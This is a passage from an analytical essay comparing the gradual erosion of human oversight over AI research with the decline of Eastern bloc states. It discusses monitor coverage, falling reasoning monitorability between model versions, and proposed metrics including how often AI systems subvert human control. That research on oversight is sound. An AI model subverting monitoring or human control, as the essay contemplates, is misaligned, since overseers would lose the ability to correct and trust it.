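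METR later independently assessed how fast AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, published on 5 November 2026, progress had about doubled, but the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached conclusions on it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

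The resemblance to East Germany is only partial. Honecker's government kept its accounts secret and let nobody criticise them, whereas Anthropic published its report and gave outsiders some access, and OpenAI itself announced the decline in monitorability. Overseers who know that a measurement is weak can correct for it.

### How AI can help overseers

AI may also increase overseers' capacity. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed logs, that companies can monitor the systems continuously, and that automating routine work could free researchers to spend more time on oversight. Employers will decide whether researchers use the time this way.

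Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the changes behind past failures of its claude.ai service and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs. Those bugs had already reached the public, so the reviewer would have added protection. But the test did not measure how many of the bugs people now catch the reviewer would miss. That number matters when automated review replaces human review, as it partly did at the company He and colleagues studied.

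Scientific peer review offers better evidence on replacing people with AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, but a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46% of a human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two people, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does.

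*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similar evidence from a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Reviewing a paper differs from monitoring an agent, but both studies suggest that AI helps overseers most when it adds to human checking.

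### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison is most useful for interpreting periods of apparent stability. Soviet protection hid how fragile the East European governments were, and well-behaved AI models could hide weak oversight in the same way. OpenAI regards good alignment as its main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer. If alignment works, years without a serious incident will reflect the models' good behavior and will be little evidence that people could stop a model that behaved badly.

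Much of the evidence from Eastern Europe, however, concerns legitimacy, which has no clear counterpart in AI. Polish workers went on strike because they felt the government had broken its promises, and young East Germans stopped feeling attached to their state. An AI system does not obey its developers in return for a good standard of living. Public trust might affect how strictly governments regulate AI companies, but losing it would not in itself make a model harder to control. The cases also differ morally, because communist parties lost control of citizens who had a right to govern themselves, and most people welcomed the result.

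AI is changing much faster than the planned economies did. They declined over about fifteen years, while the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models reach the top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years, so overseers have to keep replacing the tests. Rapid change could also make recovery easier. A company could replace a model whose reasoning is hard to read with a more readable one in its next release, whereas Hungary could not have replaced its worn-out machinery so quickly.

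Finally, the Eastern bloc's history makes it plausible that control can weaken slowly before it is lost suddenly, but it provides no rate from which to estimate how likely this is with AI. The six collapses of 1989 were so closely connected that they amount to little more than one case, and Cuba and North Korea survived much worse economic trouble.

### Signs that oversight is eroding

Companies could measure many signs of declining oversight. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has proposed tracking how much agent activity is monitored, how long review takes and how often monitors flag an agent's behaviour. Chan and colleagues would also track how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do and how often AI systems subvert human control. They would be especially concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes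 decisions while finding more defects in its work.

| Possible sign of erosion | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People comment on a smaller share of changes | Fell from 39% to 21% at one software company |
| Each reviewer has more to check | Doubled at the same company |
| Fewer of the flagged cases reach a person | About 50 of 100,000 a week at Anthropic, with no earlier figure for comparison |
| Monitors detect less when testers repeat the same tests on a new model | Monitorability fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
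| Outsiders see less of the evidence | Anthropic dropped one planned check |
| Developers stop pausing work after warnings | OpenAI still paused some of its Astra work in August 2026 |

Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own, because less human review may mean neglect or better automation. A company could partly resolve this by adding known, harmless errors to a random sample of changes in a test environment and recording how many its reviewers find. If human and automated reviewers together kept finding the same share while output tripled, the decline in human comments would be much less worrying.
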